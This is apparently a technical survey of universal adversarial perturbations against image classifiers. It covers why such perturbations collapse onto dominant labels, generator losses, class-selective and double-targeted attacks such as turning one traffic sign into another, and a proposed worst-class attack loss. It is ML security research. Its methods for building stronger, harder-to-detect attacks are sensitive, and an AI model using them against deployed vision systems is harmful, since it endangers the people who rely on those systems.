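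### The first universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built their perturbations out of DeepFool steps:

1. Start with a perturbation $v$ of zero.
2. Add $v$ to the first image. If this already changes the label, go on to the next image.
3. If it does not, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes the image to a boundary, and add that change to $v$.
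4. If $v$ now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it is high enough, or go through the images again.

The perturbations were computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested on 50,000 others. With an L-infinity limit of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% on VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled more than 30% of the test images.

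No step in this procedure specifies a target. To see which labels the perturbed images received, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet, with an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ if the perturbation made the network classify most images of class $i$ as $j$. The graph split into separate groups, and in each group most of the arrows pointed to one label. They called these *dominant labels*. The graph keeps at most one cell from each row of the attack confusion matrix, so it shows that dominant labels exist but not what share of the errors each one receives.

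The procedure probably reinforces these labels as it runs, although the paper doesn't test this. DeepFool starts from the image with $v$ already added and finds the nearest boundary. When $v$ points towards some class, adding it brings many later images closer to that class, so more of the later steps move in that direction.

### Large regions or strong features

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels fill large regions of image space and are therefore easy to reach from most images, but they did not measure these regions. Their experiment on CaffeNet examined a related question, why universal perturbations exist. For many images, they computed the smallest adversarial change, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary it reaches, and found that most of these directions lie in a small subspace. A random perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000 changed the predicted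 label of 10% of images, compared with 38% for one drawn at random from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind and 85% for the one their algorithm computed. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar small subspace for FGSM perturbations on MNIST.

Shared directions explain why one perturbation can fool a classifier on many images, but not why the classifier should assign those images to the same class. The same perturbation could change the predicted label from cat to dog on one image and from car to truck on another.

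*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) gives a different explanation, in which a universal perturbation contains features of a class that are strong enough to decide the label whatever the image. The image then acts like noise on top of the perturbation. The paper found the reverse for perturbations made for a single image, which behaved like noise themselves.

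Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured how far one label can dominate. Their attack lowers the cosine similarity between an image's features with and without the perturbation, using the last layer before the logits. This pushes the features away from their original values but not toward any chosen target. The perturbation had an L-infinity limit of 10/255. The table gives the share of all attacked ImageNet images that received the most common label, one of the three most common, or one of the five most common. The three DeiT networks are vision transformers.

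| Network | Fooling rate | Top label | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
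| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

Without an attack, each label would get about 0.1% of the images. The shares understate how unevenly the fooled images are spread across labels, because they include images that the attack failed to fool. On DeiT-B, about 93% of the fooled images were assigned to one class.

Ye and colleagues connect this with *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all images of a class nearly the same last-layer features. If so, a perturbation that fools a few images of a class should fool most of the others. When they made their perturbations from one image per class instead of fifty, the fooling rate fell by less than one percentage point on all six convolutional networks. Neural collapse explains why a perturbation works on a whole class, but it explains less well why images from different classes are given the same few labels.

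They also gave each network the perturbation alone, without an image. In all nine cases, the network assigned it to the most common landing class. This is expected if the perturbation carries that class's features, but it is not decisive. A faint pattern on an empty background could also fall into a class because the class's region is very large.

The idea of large regions fits targeted versions of the attack less well. On VGG-16, where "brain coral" was the dominant label, Ye and colleagues made perturbations for ten other target classes chosen at random. Between 73% and 84% of images were classified as the target, compared with 94% for brain coral. If large regions explained this, nearly every class would need a region close to nearly every image, and region size would no longer explain why a few labels dominate.

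*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence about features. Park and colleagues made targeted perturbations, working mainly with a ResNet-18 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. When they cut random patches out of a universal perturbation and tested each separately, the most effective patches were those in which a person could recognise the target class, such as a bird. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down, while perturbations made for one image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

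This may also explain why, in the original work, running the algorithm with the images in a different order gave perturbations that looked alike but had a cosine similarity of at most 0.1. Two perturbations could contain the same features in different places, which would make them nearly perpendicular as vectors of pixel values.

Park and colleagues varied how many images shared each perturbation. The target class became easy to recognise only when about 64 or more images shared one. They also built training sets by adding a perturbation towards a random class to each image and labelling the image with that class. A new network trained on perturbations made for single images classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Accuracy was 34.3% when 16 images shared each perturbation and 19.1% when 256 did, where chance is 10%. So perturbations made for single images contain many subtle cues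 that help a network recognise the class in real images, and sharing removes most of them. The remaining cues seem to be a smaller number of coarse, visible features.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) supports the same account with a measurement inside the network. Targeted universal perturbations significantly lowered the entropy at each layer, which the paper interprets as a sign that dominant features settle the prediction at earlier layers. Both this result and Park and colleagues' experiments concern targeted perturbations. Park and colleagues expect untargeted ones to behave similarly, because they also push most images towards one label.

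The evidence favours strong features, but the two explanations overlap. If adding a certain texture to any image raises a class's logit, then the set of images the network assigns to that class is, in a sense, large. Neither explanation predicts which class will dominate. Brain coral was the top label on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, so its dominance isn't peculiar to one network. Several labels that turn up in this work, including brain coral, window screen, spider web and jigsaw puzzle, are things with a fine repeated pattern. A faint overlay may imitate such a pattern more easily than the shape of a teapot, but this is a guess from a handful of labels.

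### How attack generators collapse

An attack generator is a neural network that outputs adversarial perturbations. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained generators to make both universal and image-dependent perturbations. For a universal perturbation, they fed the generator a fixed pattern of random numbers, scaled its output to the size limit and added it to a batch of images. They then passed these images through the classifier, computed a loss and backpropagated it to update only the generator's weights. For image-dependent perturbations, the generator took the image itself as input. Training is slow, but the finished generator needs one pass per image, which took 0.28 milliseconds in an attack on Inception-v3.

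The universal generator can collapse onto one label for the same reason as the DeepFool procedure. It produced a perturbation with a bird-like shape in one corner when attacking VGG-16 with an L2 limit. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that a bird pattern fooled the most images.

Generators that see the image also converged to simple patterns that changed the label of most images, although the patterns included some features of the image. Such a generator could in principle push each image to its own runner-up class, but its weights are shared across images, and one pattern that works on most images is probably easier to learn than a thousand separate ones. The paper doesn't count the classes that the perturbed images end up in, so the evidence that they collapse into a few is indirect.

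The choice of loss affects how much each image counts in training. Let $y$ be the class that the attack tries to move an image away from. The three losses below all push a given image in the same direction, towards wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. They differ in the weight they give to that image compared with the rest of the batch. (The weights assume that the loss is computed separately for each image.)

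| Loss that the attack lowers | Weight of an image | $p_y=0.9$ | $p_y=0.5$ | $p_y=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p_y$ (plain cross-entropy, reversed) | $1-p_y$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| $-\log(-\log p_y)$ (Poursaeed and colleagues) | $(1-p_y)/(-\log p_y)$ | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| $-\log(1-p_y)$ (the NAG generator) | $p_y$ | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With plain cross-entropy, an image that already fools the classifier counts about ten times as much as one whose true label still has probability 0.9, so the attack keeps strengthening the label it already produces. The other two losses shift weight towards images that do not yet fool the classifier. But all three losses depend only on $p_y$, so an attack that sends every image to one class can score as well as one that spreads its errors across classes.

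The last loss in the table comes from Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, in *NAG*, short for "network for adversary generation". Their generator turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation, so that each new draw can give a different one. With the fooling loss alone, they point out, the generator might learn only a limited set of effective perturbations. They therefore added a diversity term. For a batch of $B$ images $x_n$ with perturbations $\delta_n$, it is

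$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\,f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

where $\delta_{n'}$ is another perturbation from the same batch, $f$ gives the classifier's softmax probabilities and $d$ is the cosine distance. Lowering this term makes two perturbations of the same image produce different predictions. The total loss gives it the same weight as the fooling loss.

To test for dominant labels, Mopuri and colleagues attacked VGG-F with ten perturbations from the generator and averaged the counts of predicted labels over 50,000 images. The 257 most common classes covered 95% of the predictions, compared with 173 for the original universal perturbation. The fooling rates were similar, at 94.1% and 93.7% respectively. The most common labels were jigsaw puzzle, maypole, otter, dome and electric fan.

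These figures are weak evidence that each perturbation spreads its errors more widely. The diversity term compares different perturbations on one image, not different images under one perturbation. It would be satisfied if the first perturbation made the classifier label every image a jigsaw puzzle and the second made it label every image a maypole. Averaging over ten such perturbations would raise the number of classes, even though each perturbation still had a single dominant label. A 95% threshold is also a poor measure of how dominant the most common labels are, since one class could receive 80% of the predictions and 172 others could share the next 15%. The two attacks differ in more than the diversity term, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the change is due to that term.

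### A filter with a few dozen numbers

The 2026 attack in *Almost for Free* has far fewer parameters than a generator. It slides a small grid of weights over the image, so that each pixel's change is a weighted sum of the pixels around it. With one 5-by-5 grid per colour channel, it has 75 parameters. The perturbation differs between images because it depends on their edges and textures, yet some labels still dominate. Sharing only the parameters is apparently enough to cause this.

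To optimise the filter $k$, the attack minimises

$$-\sum_x \ell\big(x + x * k,\ f(x)\big) + \lambda\lVert k\rVert_2^2$$

where $x*k$ is the filtered image, $f(x)$ is the classifier's original label and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. The second term keeps the perturbation faint. If $\ell$ is cross-entropy, images that the filter already fools have the most influence, as in the first row of the table above.

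On a ResNet-50, the results for two strengths were:

| | Stronger filter | Fainter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change to a pixel value (0 to 255) | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| Most common landing class | swing, 20.1% | window screen, 39.1% |
| Share of the second class | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Share of the third class | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of successful attacks, and the typical change is the root mean square implied by the paper's measure of image quality. The two filters had none of their top five classes in common. Warnecke and Rieck, who designed the attack, think the tighter limit restricts the filter, so it settles on one class, while a stronger filter can produce several. This is plausible, but the comparison covers one network and two settings. The optimisation can also reach different solutions from run to run, which could explain some of the difference.

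Both filters were much less concentrated than the perturbations that Ye and colleagues made for most of their networks.

### Choosing which classes to attack

Shared perturbations fool some source classes more often than others, just as they favour some landing classes. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the average fooling rate on VGG-16 was 46%, but 77 ImageNet classes had a rate below 20% and 37 had a rate above 80%. An attacker optimising an average objective has little reason to work on the resistant classes, a problem that a worst-class loss addresses.

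Some attackers may want a perturbation that affects only a few chosen classes, because it could go undetected for longer than one that makes a system fail on everything. Making the perturbation from images of those classes alone does not limit its effect to them. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) found that perturbations made for one source class were still very effective against the others.

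Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, instead gave the selected classes and the rest separate loss terms:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{selected}} + \beta\,L_{\text{other}}$$

For an image of a selected class, the loss is the margin, or zero once the margin is negative, so fooled images stop affecting updates to the perturbation. For any other image, the loss is the cross-entropy for the original label, which the attack now minimises. Half of each batch comes from the selected classes, however few these are.

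The table shows the effect of each choice on CIFAR-100 with five selected classes. Accuracy without an attack was 65.2% on the selected classes and 70.4% on the other 95.

| How the perturbation was made | Drop on selected classes | Drop on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Images of selected classes only | 63.2 points | 53.7 points |
| Both groups, cross-entropy for each | 60.4 points | 50.5 points |
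| Both groups, margin loss, batches drawn from all classes | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Both groups, margin loss, half of each batch selected | 48.8 points | 17.3 points |

Under the last version, the network correctly classified 16.4% of images in the selected classes and 53.1% of images in the others. The attack was selective, but accuracy on the other classes still fell by about a quarter. On CIFAR-10, with the first five classes selected, a ResNet-20's accuracy fell by 81.5 percentage points on those classes and 10.2 on the rest.

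On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues attacked groups of three related classes with a larger perturbation limit of 15 out of 255. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 12.9 to 20.4 points, depending on the group and the network. Losses on the selected classes varied far more. ResNet-152 lost 78.7 points on aircraft, but VGG-16 lost 20.0 on "space objects", hardly more than the 18.5 it lost on the other classes. The perturbations were sometimes no longer selective when applied to a different network. One made for aircraft on VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about two points on both the aircraft classes and the others.

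A *double-targeted* perturbation fixes the landing class too. Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to turn one source class into one chosen landing class, for example "turn right ahead" into "turn left ahead", and to leave all other signs alone. The loss for the selected class has two parts. With $p$ for the original label and $s$ for the chosen landing class, they are

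$$\max\Big(z_p-\max_{i\neq p} z_i,\ 0\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad \max\Big(\max_{i\neq s} z_i - z_s,\ -D\Big)$$

The first part lowers the original label's score until it is no longer the highest. The second raises the landing class's score until it leads by $D$. As before, a cross-entropy term with weight $\alpha$ protects the other classes, and each batch is half selected and half not.

Benz and colleagues tried ten pairs of classes on each of five datasets. The table gives average results, with the share of images that the classifier assigned to the chosen landing class.

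| Dataset and network | Classes | From the selected class | From other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 10 | 81.7% | 24.7% |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-20 | 43 | 78.3% | 1.6% |
| Satellite images, ResNet-50 | 10 | 95.9% | 26.6% |
| Household objects, ResNet-50 | 98 | 99.5% | 31.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 73.4% | 16.7% |

The attack was most selective on traffic signs. Benz and colleagues think this is because images of the same sign vary so little.

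Elsewhere, the attacks are easier to notice than the rates for other classes suggest. On ImageNet, 16.7% of the images from each of 999 classes end up in the landing class. If all classes are equally common, the selected class supplies only about 0.4% of the images that end up there, and the landing label appears on about one image in six instead of one in a thousand. For the traffic signs, the selected class would supply just over half. The last column also omits images of other classes that the perturbation pushes into a third class.

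Without the protective term, an attack that uses only images of one source class also sends most images of other classes to the landing class. In tests on four of the pairs, this happened to 98.7% of the other classes' images on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on ImageNet. Raising $\alpha$ protects more of these images but weakens the attack. For one pair on ImageNet, doubling $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut the share of other classes' images sent to the landing class from 21.4% to 9.0%, and the share of the selected class's images from 94% to 90%. At $\alpha = 10$, the attack no longer worked on the selected class.

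## A loss on the worst class in the batch

When an attacker trains a universal perturbation or generator on an average loss, the attack can remain weak against resistant classes. A *worst-class loss* instead measures the attack on the class where it does worst.

No published attack appears to use this loss with images grouped by true class. Li and colleagues measured which wrong labels FGSM and DeepFool favour but did not propose a loss to change that preference. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes the Jitter loss as an attempt to fool a wider range of classes, but Jitter does not compare one class with another. The analysis below is therefore derived from a more general method for worst-case problems. Its examples are calculations, and there are no test results for the class version.

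### The objective

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the attacker trains, such as the pixel values of a universal perturbation or the weights of a generator. For image $i$, let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be an attack loss that rises as the classifier does worse, such as the cross-entropy for the true class. If $B_c$ is the set of images in a batch whose true class is $c$, the average attack loss for that class is

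$$L_c(\theta)=\frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{i\in B_c}\ell_i(\theta)$$

and the attacker solves

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{c}\ L_c(\theta)$$

where the minimum covers the classes that appear in the batch.

The usual objective adds up the losses of all images regardless of class. *GAP++* (2020), for example, describes the traditional loss for an untargeted attack as a sum of cross-entropies between the classifier's original and new predictions. In such a sum, a class with ten images in the batch counts five times as much as a class with two. Dividing by $|B_c|$ removes this effect. Taking the minimum also prevents a high loss on one class from making up for a low loss on another.

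Cross-entropy is a risky choice for $\ell$ because it has no upper limit, so a single image with a high loss can hide a class's resistance to the attack. Suppose a class has six images in the batch. One has a loss of 12, but the classifier is still confident and right about the other five, which have losses of 0.1 each, so the class average is 2.08. In a second class, also with six images, the classifier gives each image's true class a probability of 0.2 and some wrong class 0.7. The attack has succeeded on all six, but their average loss is only 1.61, so the worst-class loss would select the second class for more work.

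Capping each image's loss avoids the problem. If the attacker uses the negative of the margin and ignores anything above 1, the class with six successes scores 1 and the class with one success scores at most −1.7. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) masks out the images on which its targeted attack has already succeeded. Without this mask, handwritten 1s and 7s that the attack aimed at "2" gained extra marks and began to look like a 2. The mask works image by image, so a resistant class gains influence only because more of its images remain.

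### Training the attack

The training loop differs from the usual one only in how it combines the losses:

1. Draw a batch with several images of each class.
2. Apply the current perturbation or generator, keeping each change within the size limit.
3. Run the classifier and compute the attack loss for each image.
4. Average the losses within each class and find the class with the lowest average.
5. Backpropagate from that average alone and change $\theta$ to raise it.
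6. Return to the first step with a new batch.

When a single class $c^*$ has the lowest loss, the gradient of the minimum is $\nabla L_{c^*}$. When several classes tie, the minimum has a kink and no single gradient, but any weighted average of the tied classes' gradients can serve as a substitute, called a *subgradient*. Following the gradient of just one tied class can lower the loss of another, so an update does not always increase the minimum.

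Suppose, for example, that $\theta$ is a single number $v$ between 0 and 1, and the losses for two classes are $L_A = 3v$ and $L_B = 1-v$. Raising $v$ strengthens the attack on A but weakens it on B. The average loss is highest at $v=1$, where A's loss is 3 and B's is 0. A worst-class objective instead maximizes the lower of the two losses, which is highest at $v=0.25$, where both are 0.75.

The loop does not settle at 0.25 if its steps are too large. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.3 to $v$ when A has the lower loss and subtracts 0.1 when B does. Starting from 0.2, $v$ moves to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and back to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps shrink the swings but slow training.

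### A soft minimum and class weights

Another way to reduce the swings is to let every class contribute, with more weight on those where the attack is doing badly. For $K$ classes, the soft minimum is

$$S_\tau = -\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} e^{-L_c/\tau}\right)$$

Its gradient is the weighted average $\sum_c w_c \nabla L_c$, where

$$w_c=\frac{e^{-L_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-L_k/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the worst class. The table gives the weights for three classes with attack losses of 0.5, 1 and 2.

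| τ | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% |

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the soft minimum approaches the ordinary minimum, and when $\tau$ is very large, it approaches the plain average over classes. In the two-class example, $\tau = 0.5$ stops the cycle without a smaller step size. $v$ settles at about 0.39, where A's loss is 1.16 and B's is 0.61, but B's loss stays below the 0.75 that the attack could have reached on both classes.

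The same problem can also be written as a game over class weights:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{w}\ \sum_c w_c L_c(\theta),\qquad w_c\ge 0,\quad \sum_c w_c=1$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the sum is lowest when all the weight is on the class with the lowest loss, so this is the same objective as before. The attacker alternates between two updates, one that changes $\theta$ to raise the weighted loss and one that shifts weight towards the classes with low losses. A common rule for the second update multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta L_c}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Unlike the weights of the soft minimum, these carry over from one batch to the next.

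In the two-class example, the weights balance at 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B, because A's loss changes three times as fast. If an attacker fixed the weights at these values, the weighted loss would be 0.75 for every value of $v$. That would give the attack no direction, so the attacker has to keep adjusting the weights as the losses change.

*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) and *WAT* (2023) use similar games to train classifiers. The first learns how often to sample each class, and the second proves a bound on the worst class's loss. Fixing the weights by hand is simpler. The "asymmetric adversarial training" in *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance* (2019) computes perturbations only for the rare class, in effect giving that class a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero.

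### Min-max attacks on models, images and transformations

The nearest tested method comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, published in 2021. They look for one perturbation that works in several "domains" at once. The domains are different classifiers, different images or different transformations of an image, but not classes. If $F_i(\delta)$ is the loss in domain $i$, which here falls as the attack improves, the attacker solves

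$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\left\lVert w-\frac{1}{K}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The last term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. An earlier version, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (2019), explains that without this term all the weight goes to one domain at a time, which makes the optimisation unstable.

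The term has much the same role as $\tau$ in the soft minimum, although it can give some domains no weight. For the three classes in the table, with the signs reversed, the weights would be 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% with $\gamma = 4$, and 75%, 25% and zero with $\gamma = 1$.

Each iteration takes one PGD step on the perturbation and one gradient step on the weights, then projects the weights to the nearest non-negative values that sum to one. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the method converges to a point where neither update makes further progress, though this may not be the best possible attack. The method took 1.31 times as long as PGD on the average loss.

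Wang and colleagues first attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits with the same perturbation, using an L-infinity limit of 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. PGD on the average loss reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to 1.1% and 0.1%, but the other two still classified 41.1% and 35.0% of the images correctly. The min-max attack brought the four accuracies to 2.5%, 0.4%, 7.4% and 5.8%. The share of images that all four classifiers misclassified rose from 48.2% to 90.2%.

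Average success also rose, from 80.7% to 96.0%, which is possible because an attack on the average loss does not directly maximise average success. The loss in these experiments improved as a wrong label's lead grew, up to 50 logits, so PGD could keep raising the lead on classifiers it had already fooled. Clipping the loss at 40 raised the share of images that fooled all four classifiers to 71.5%, which suggests that the loss, not averaging itself, caused part of the average attack's weakness. A lower cap might have closed more of the gap, but the comparison does not include one.

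The weights also had to adapt during the attack. The weight on one resistant classifier rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack began to fool it. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack with the final average weights from the start, it fooled all four classifiers on only 77.8% of images.

Their experiment with universal perturbations is closer to the class problem. They divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into small groups and made one perturbation for each group, treating each image as a domain. The table shows results for groups of five and ten, first for the average loss and then for the min-max attack.

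| Network | Average success, groups of 5 | All 5 fooled | Average success, groups of 10 | All 10 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | 82.8%, 85.0% | 40.2%, 55.7% | 71.2%, 65.6% | 4.5%, 11.8% |
| LeNetV2 | 88.3%, 91.2% | 55.0%, 63.6% | 72.0%, 82.9% | 8.9%, 25.1% |
| VGG16 | 88.7%, 89.0% | 55.2%, 63.3% | 85.9%, 79.1% | 22.4%, 30.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.8%, 71.2% | 19.6%, 33.7% | 59.0%, 45.5% | 0.4%, 2.4% |

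The min-max attack fooled every image in a group more often in all cases, including groups of two and four. Its average success was usually higher too, but with ten images per group it fell on three of the four networks. On GoogLeNet it fell by 13.6 points, and the attack still fooled only 2.4% of the groups completely. When a shared perturbation has little chance of fooling every image, weight on the most resistant ones is mostly wasted. A class that no perturbation can affect would cause the same problem for a worst-class loss.

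The learned weights also indicated which images were hard to attack. In one group of five digits, all the weight went to a single image. Attacked alone, that image needed a change with an L2 length of 3.04, compared with 1.35 to 1.95 for the other four. Class weights could similarly show which classes are hard to attack with a shared perturbation.

The transformation experiments grouped each image with five altered copies, such as flipped, brightened and cropped ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, the min-max attack raised the share of complete successes from 55.9% to 60.0%. It did so by becoming slightly weaker on the unaltered image, where accuracy rose from 10.8% to 12.1%, and stronger on horizontally flipped copies, where accuracy fell from 21.9% to 18.1%.

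These results show that the optimisation works when the domains are few and fixed. A class is harder because its loss is an average over many images, and each batch contains only a few of them. Wang and colleagues also tested each universal perturbation on the images used to make it. A worst-class attack would need to work on new images of each class, which these experiments did not test.

### A ten-class comparison

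Suppose a classifier labels every image correctly in a balanced test set with ten classes, one of which is "frog". One attack makes it label every image "frog", as a universal perturbation or a collapsed generator might. This attack fools the classifier on every image in the other nine classes and on none of the frogs. A second attack fools it on 80% of the images in each class.

| Attack | Average fooling rate | Worst-class fooling rate |
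|---|---|---|
| Every image becomes "frog" | 90% | 0% |
| Even across classes | 80% | 80% |

An attacker who maximises the average prefers the first attack, and one who maximises the worst class prefers the second. The training losses can rank the attacks in the same way. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.01 on the images that become "frog" and 0.99 on the frogs, the first attack has an average cross-entropy of 4.15 and a worst-class loss of 0.01. The second attack has a loss of 1.91 on both measures if the true-class probabilities are 0.1 on its successes and 0.7 on its failures.

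The worst-class objective can also give strange rankings, such as placing an attack that fools only 1% of each class above one that turns everything into "frog". Combining the two objectives makes such results less likely. If the attacker maximises $(1-\lambda)$ times the average rate plus $\lambda$ times the worst-class rate, the "frog" attack scores $0.9(1-\lambda)$, while the even attack, which fools 80% of each class, scores 0.8. The even attack scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/9.

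With more classes, an average objective penalizes failure on a single class even less. On a balanced set with 1,000 classes, an attack that makes the classifier label every image "window screen" fails only on real window screens and still has a fooling rate of 99.9%.

### When each image has its own perturbation

A worst-class loss changes the result only if different classes have to share something, such as the pixel changes of a universal perturbation or the weights of a generator. FGSM and PGD normally compute a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image, so making the attack stronger on a cat does not make it weaker on a dog. The objective then separates:

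$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \min_c\ \frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{i\in B_c}\ell_i(\delta_i)=\min_c\ \frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{i\in B_c}\ \max_{\delta_i}\ \ell_i(\delta_i)$$

The right-hand side uses the strongest allowed attack on every image, which also maximizes the average loss. Any remaining difference between classes comes from the classifier and the images, and no weighting of classes can remove it.

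Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, define a general FGSM for losses computed on a whole batch. It takes the gradient of the batch loss with respect to every image and applies the sign to each entry. They point out that any attack on single images is a trivial case of this. A worst-class loss fits the definition too, and its gradient with respect to image $i$ of class $c$ is

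$$\frac{w_c}{|B_c|}\nabla \ell_i$$

The factor in front of the gradient is a single positive number whenever the class has some weight. It does not change the gradient's signs, so FGSM changes the image exactly as before.

With the hard minimum, the loss can weaken the attack. All classes except the worst have a weight of zero, so their gradients are zero and FGSM leaves their images unchanged. In a balanced batch with ten classes, FGSM would attack only a tenth of the images. PGD would attack one class at each step, so 20 steps would give each class two steps on average. With a step size of 2/255, two steps can change a pixel value by at most 4/255, which is half the allowed change if the limit is 8/255. A soft minimum avoids this because every class keeps some weight, but it gives the same sign steps as ordinary PGD.

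DeepFool has no loss to reweight. It moves each image toward the nearest decision boundary, regardless of the other images in the batch. Class weights would matter if the attacker limited the total change across the batch, because larger changes to images of one class would leave less for the others. Standard versions of these attacks have no such limit.

The objective also separates by class if each source class has its own universal perturbation, because each class's loss then depends only on that perturbation. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* computes such perturbations from the network's weights, without training images or repeated optimisation.

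The scale of a batch loss can affect per-image attacks, for example through rounding. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ImageNet networks with a one-step gradient attack and 32-step PGD, in batches of 1 to 128 images. They used the mean cross-entropy over each batch, the default in common software. Larger batches made every attack weaker. In the most extreme case, PGD with an L2 limit fooled Inception-v3 on 94.5% of images when it attacked them one at a time, and on 85.5% in batches of 128.

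This drop should not happen in exact arithmetic, because dividing a loss by 128 does not change the direction of its gradient. Redgrave and Crum attribute it to gradients that become too small for the computer to represent well. The drop disappeared when they summed the losses instead of averaging them. Halving the numerical precision weakened the attacks at every batch size, but in large batches the summed loss at low precision often did better than the mean loss at full precision. The drop was larger under L2 limits than under L-infinity limits. Software may add a small constant to the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero, which could explain part of that difference, but they did not test this.

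A worst-class loss can shrink some gradients further, because a class may have a weight of less than 1%. To counter this, it is better to choose the weights from the class averages and then multiply the whole loss by a constant than to sum the losses within each class. When losses are positive, a class with two images would usually have a lower sum than a class with ten, so a loss based on sums would select classes for being rare in the batch.

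### How large the batch has to be

For a shared perturbation or a generator, the batch has to contain the class on which the attack does worst. If there are $C$ equally common classes and the attacker draws $n$ images at random, the probability that a given class is missing is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^n$$

A batch of 64 images has about a 0.1% chance of missing the worst class when there are ten classes, and a 53% chance when there are 100. With 100 classes, training would therefore target some other class in more than half of the batches. Reducing the chance of missing the worst class to 1% would take a batch of about 460 images. With 1,000 classes, a batch of 64 misses any given class 94% of the time.

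A few images per class are not enough to identify the worst class reliably. Suppose the attack succeeds on exactly 80% of images in each of ten classes, and every batch contains six images per class. The lowest success rate among the ten will average about 53% by chance alone, although no class is harder to attack than the rest. If the loss used a hard minimum over classes, this noise would determine most of its updates.

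Attackers could draw a fixed number of images from each class, or keep a running average of each class's loss over recent batches. With 100 classes, they could sample ten at a time and update only their averages. Persistent class weights have a similar effect, since one unlucky batch changes them only a little. But a running average describes an earlier version of the attack, so it may keep favouring a class after the attack has improved on it.

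Batch size also matters for shared perturbations that don't use class groups. *Decision-BADGE* (2023) makes universal perturbations for an attacker who sees only the classifier's predicted labels. With about 200,000 updates in each case, success rose from 21.0% for single images to 83.4% for batches of 32 and 87.7% for batches of 256. A batch of 512 did no better, at 87.4%, and training took almost twice as long as with 256. An update based on one image tends to suit that image and not the rest, so a worst-class loss that uses only a few images from one class may have a similar problem.

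In *Multi-attacks* (2023), a single perturbation has to make the classifier assign each image in a batch its own chosen label. After 200 optimisation steps, it succeeded on every image in batches of about 160 or fewer. Larger batches gave more successes in total but left some images out. According to the paper, this happens because the optimiser can keep working on an image that already has its target label while making no progress on others where the attack has failed. A minimum over images would give those failures more weight, but a perturbation of limited size may be unable to produce every target label.

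### Equal source rates and landing classes

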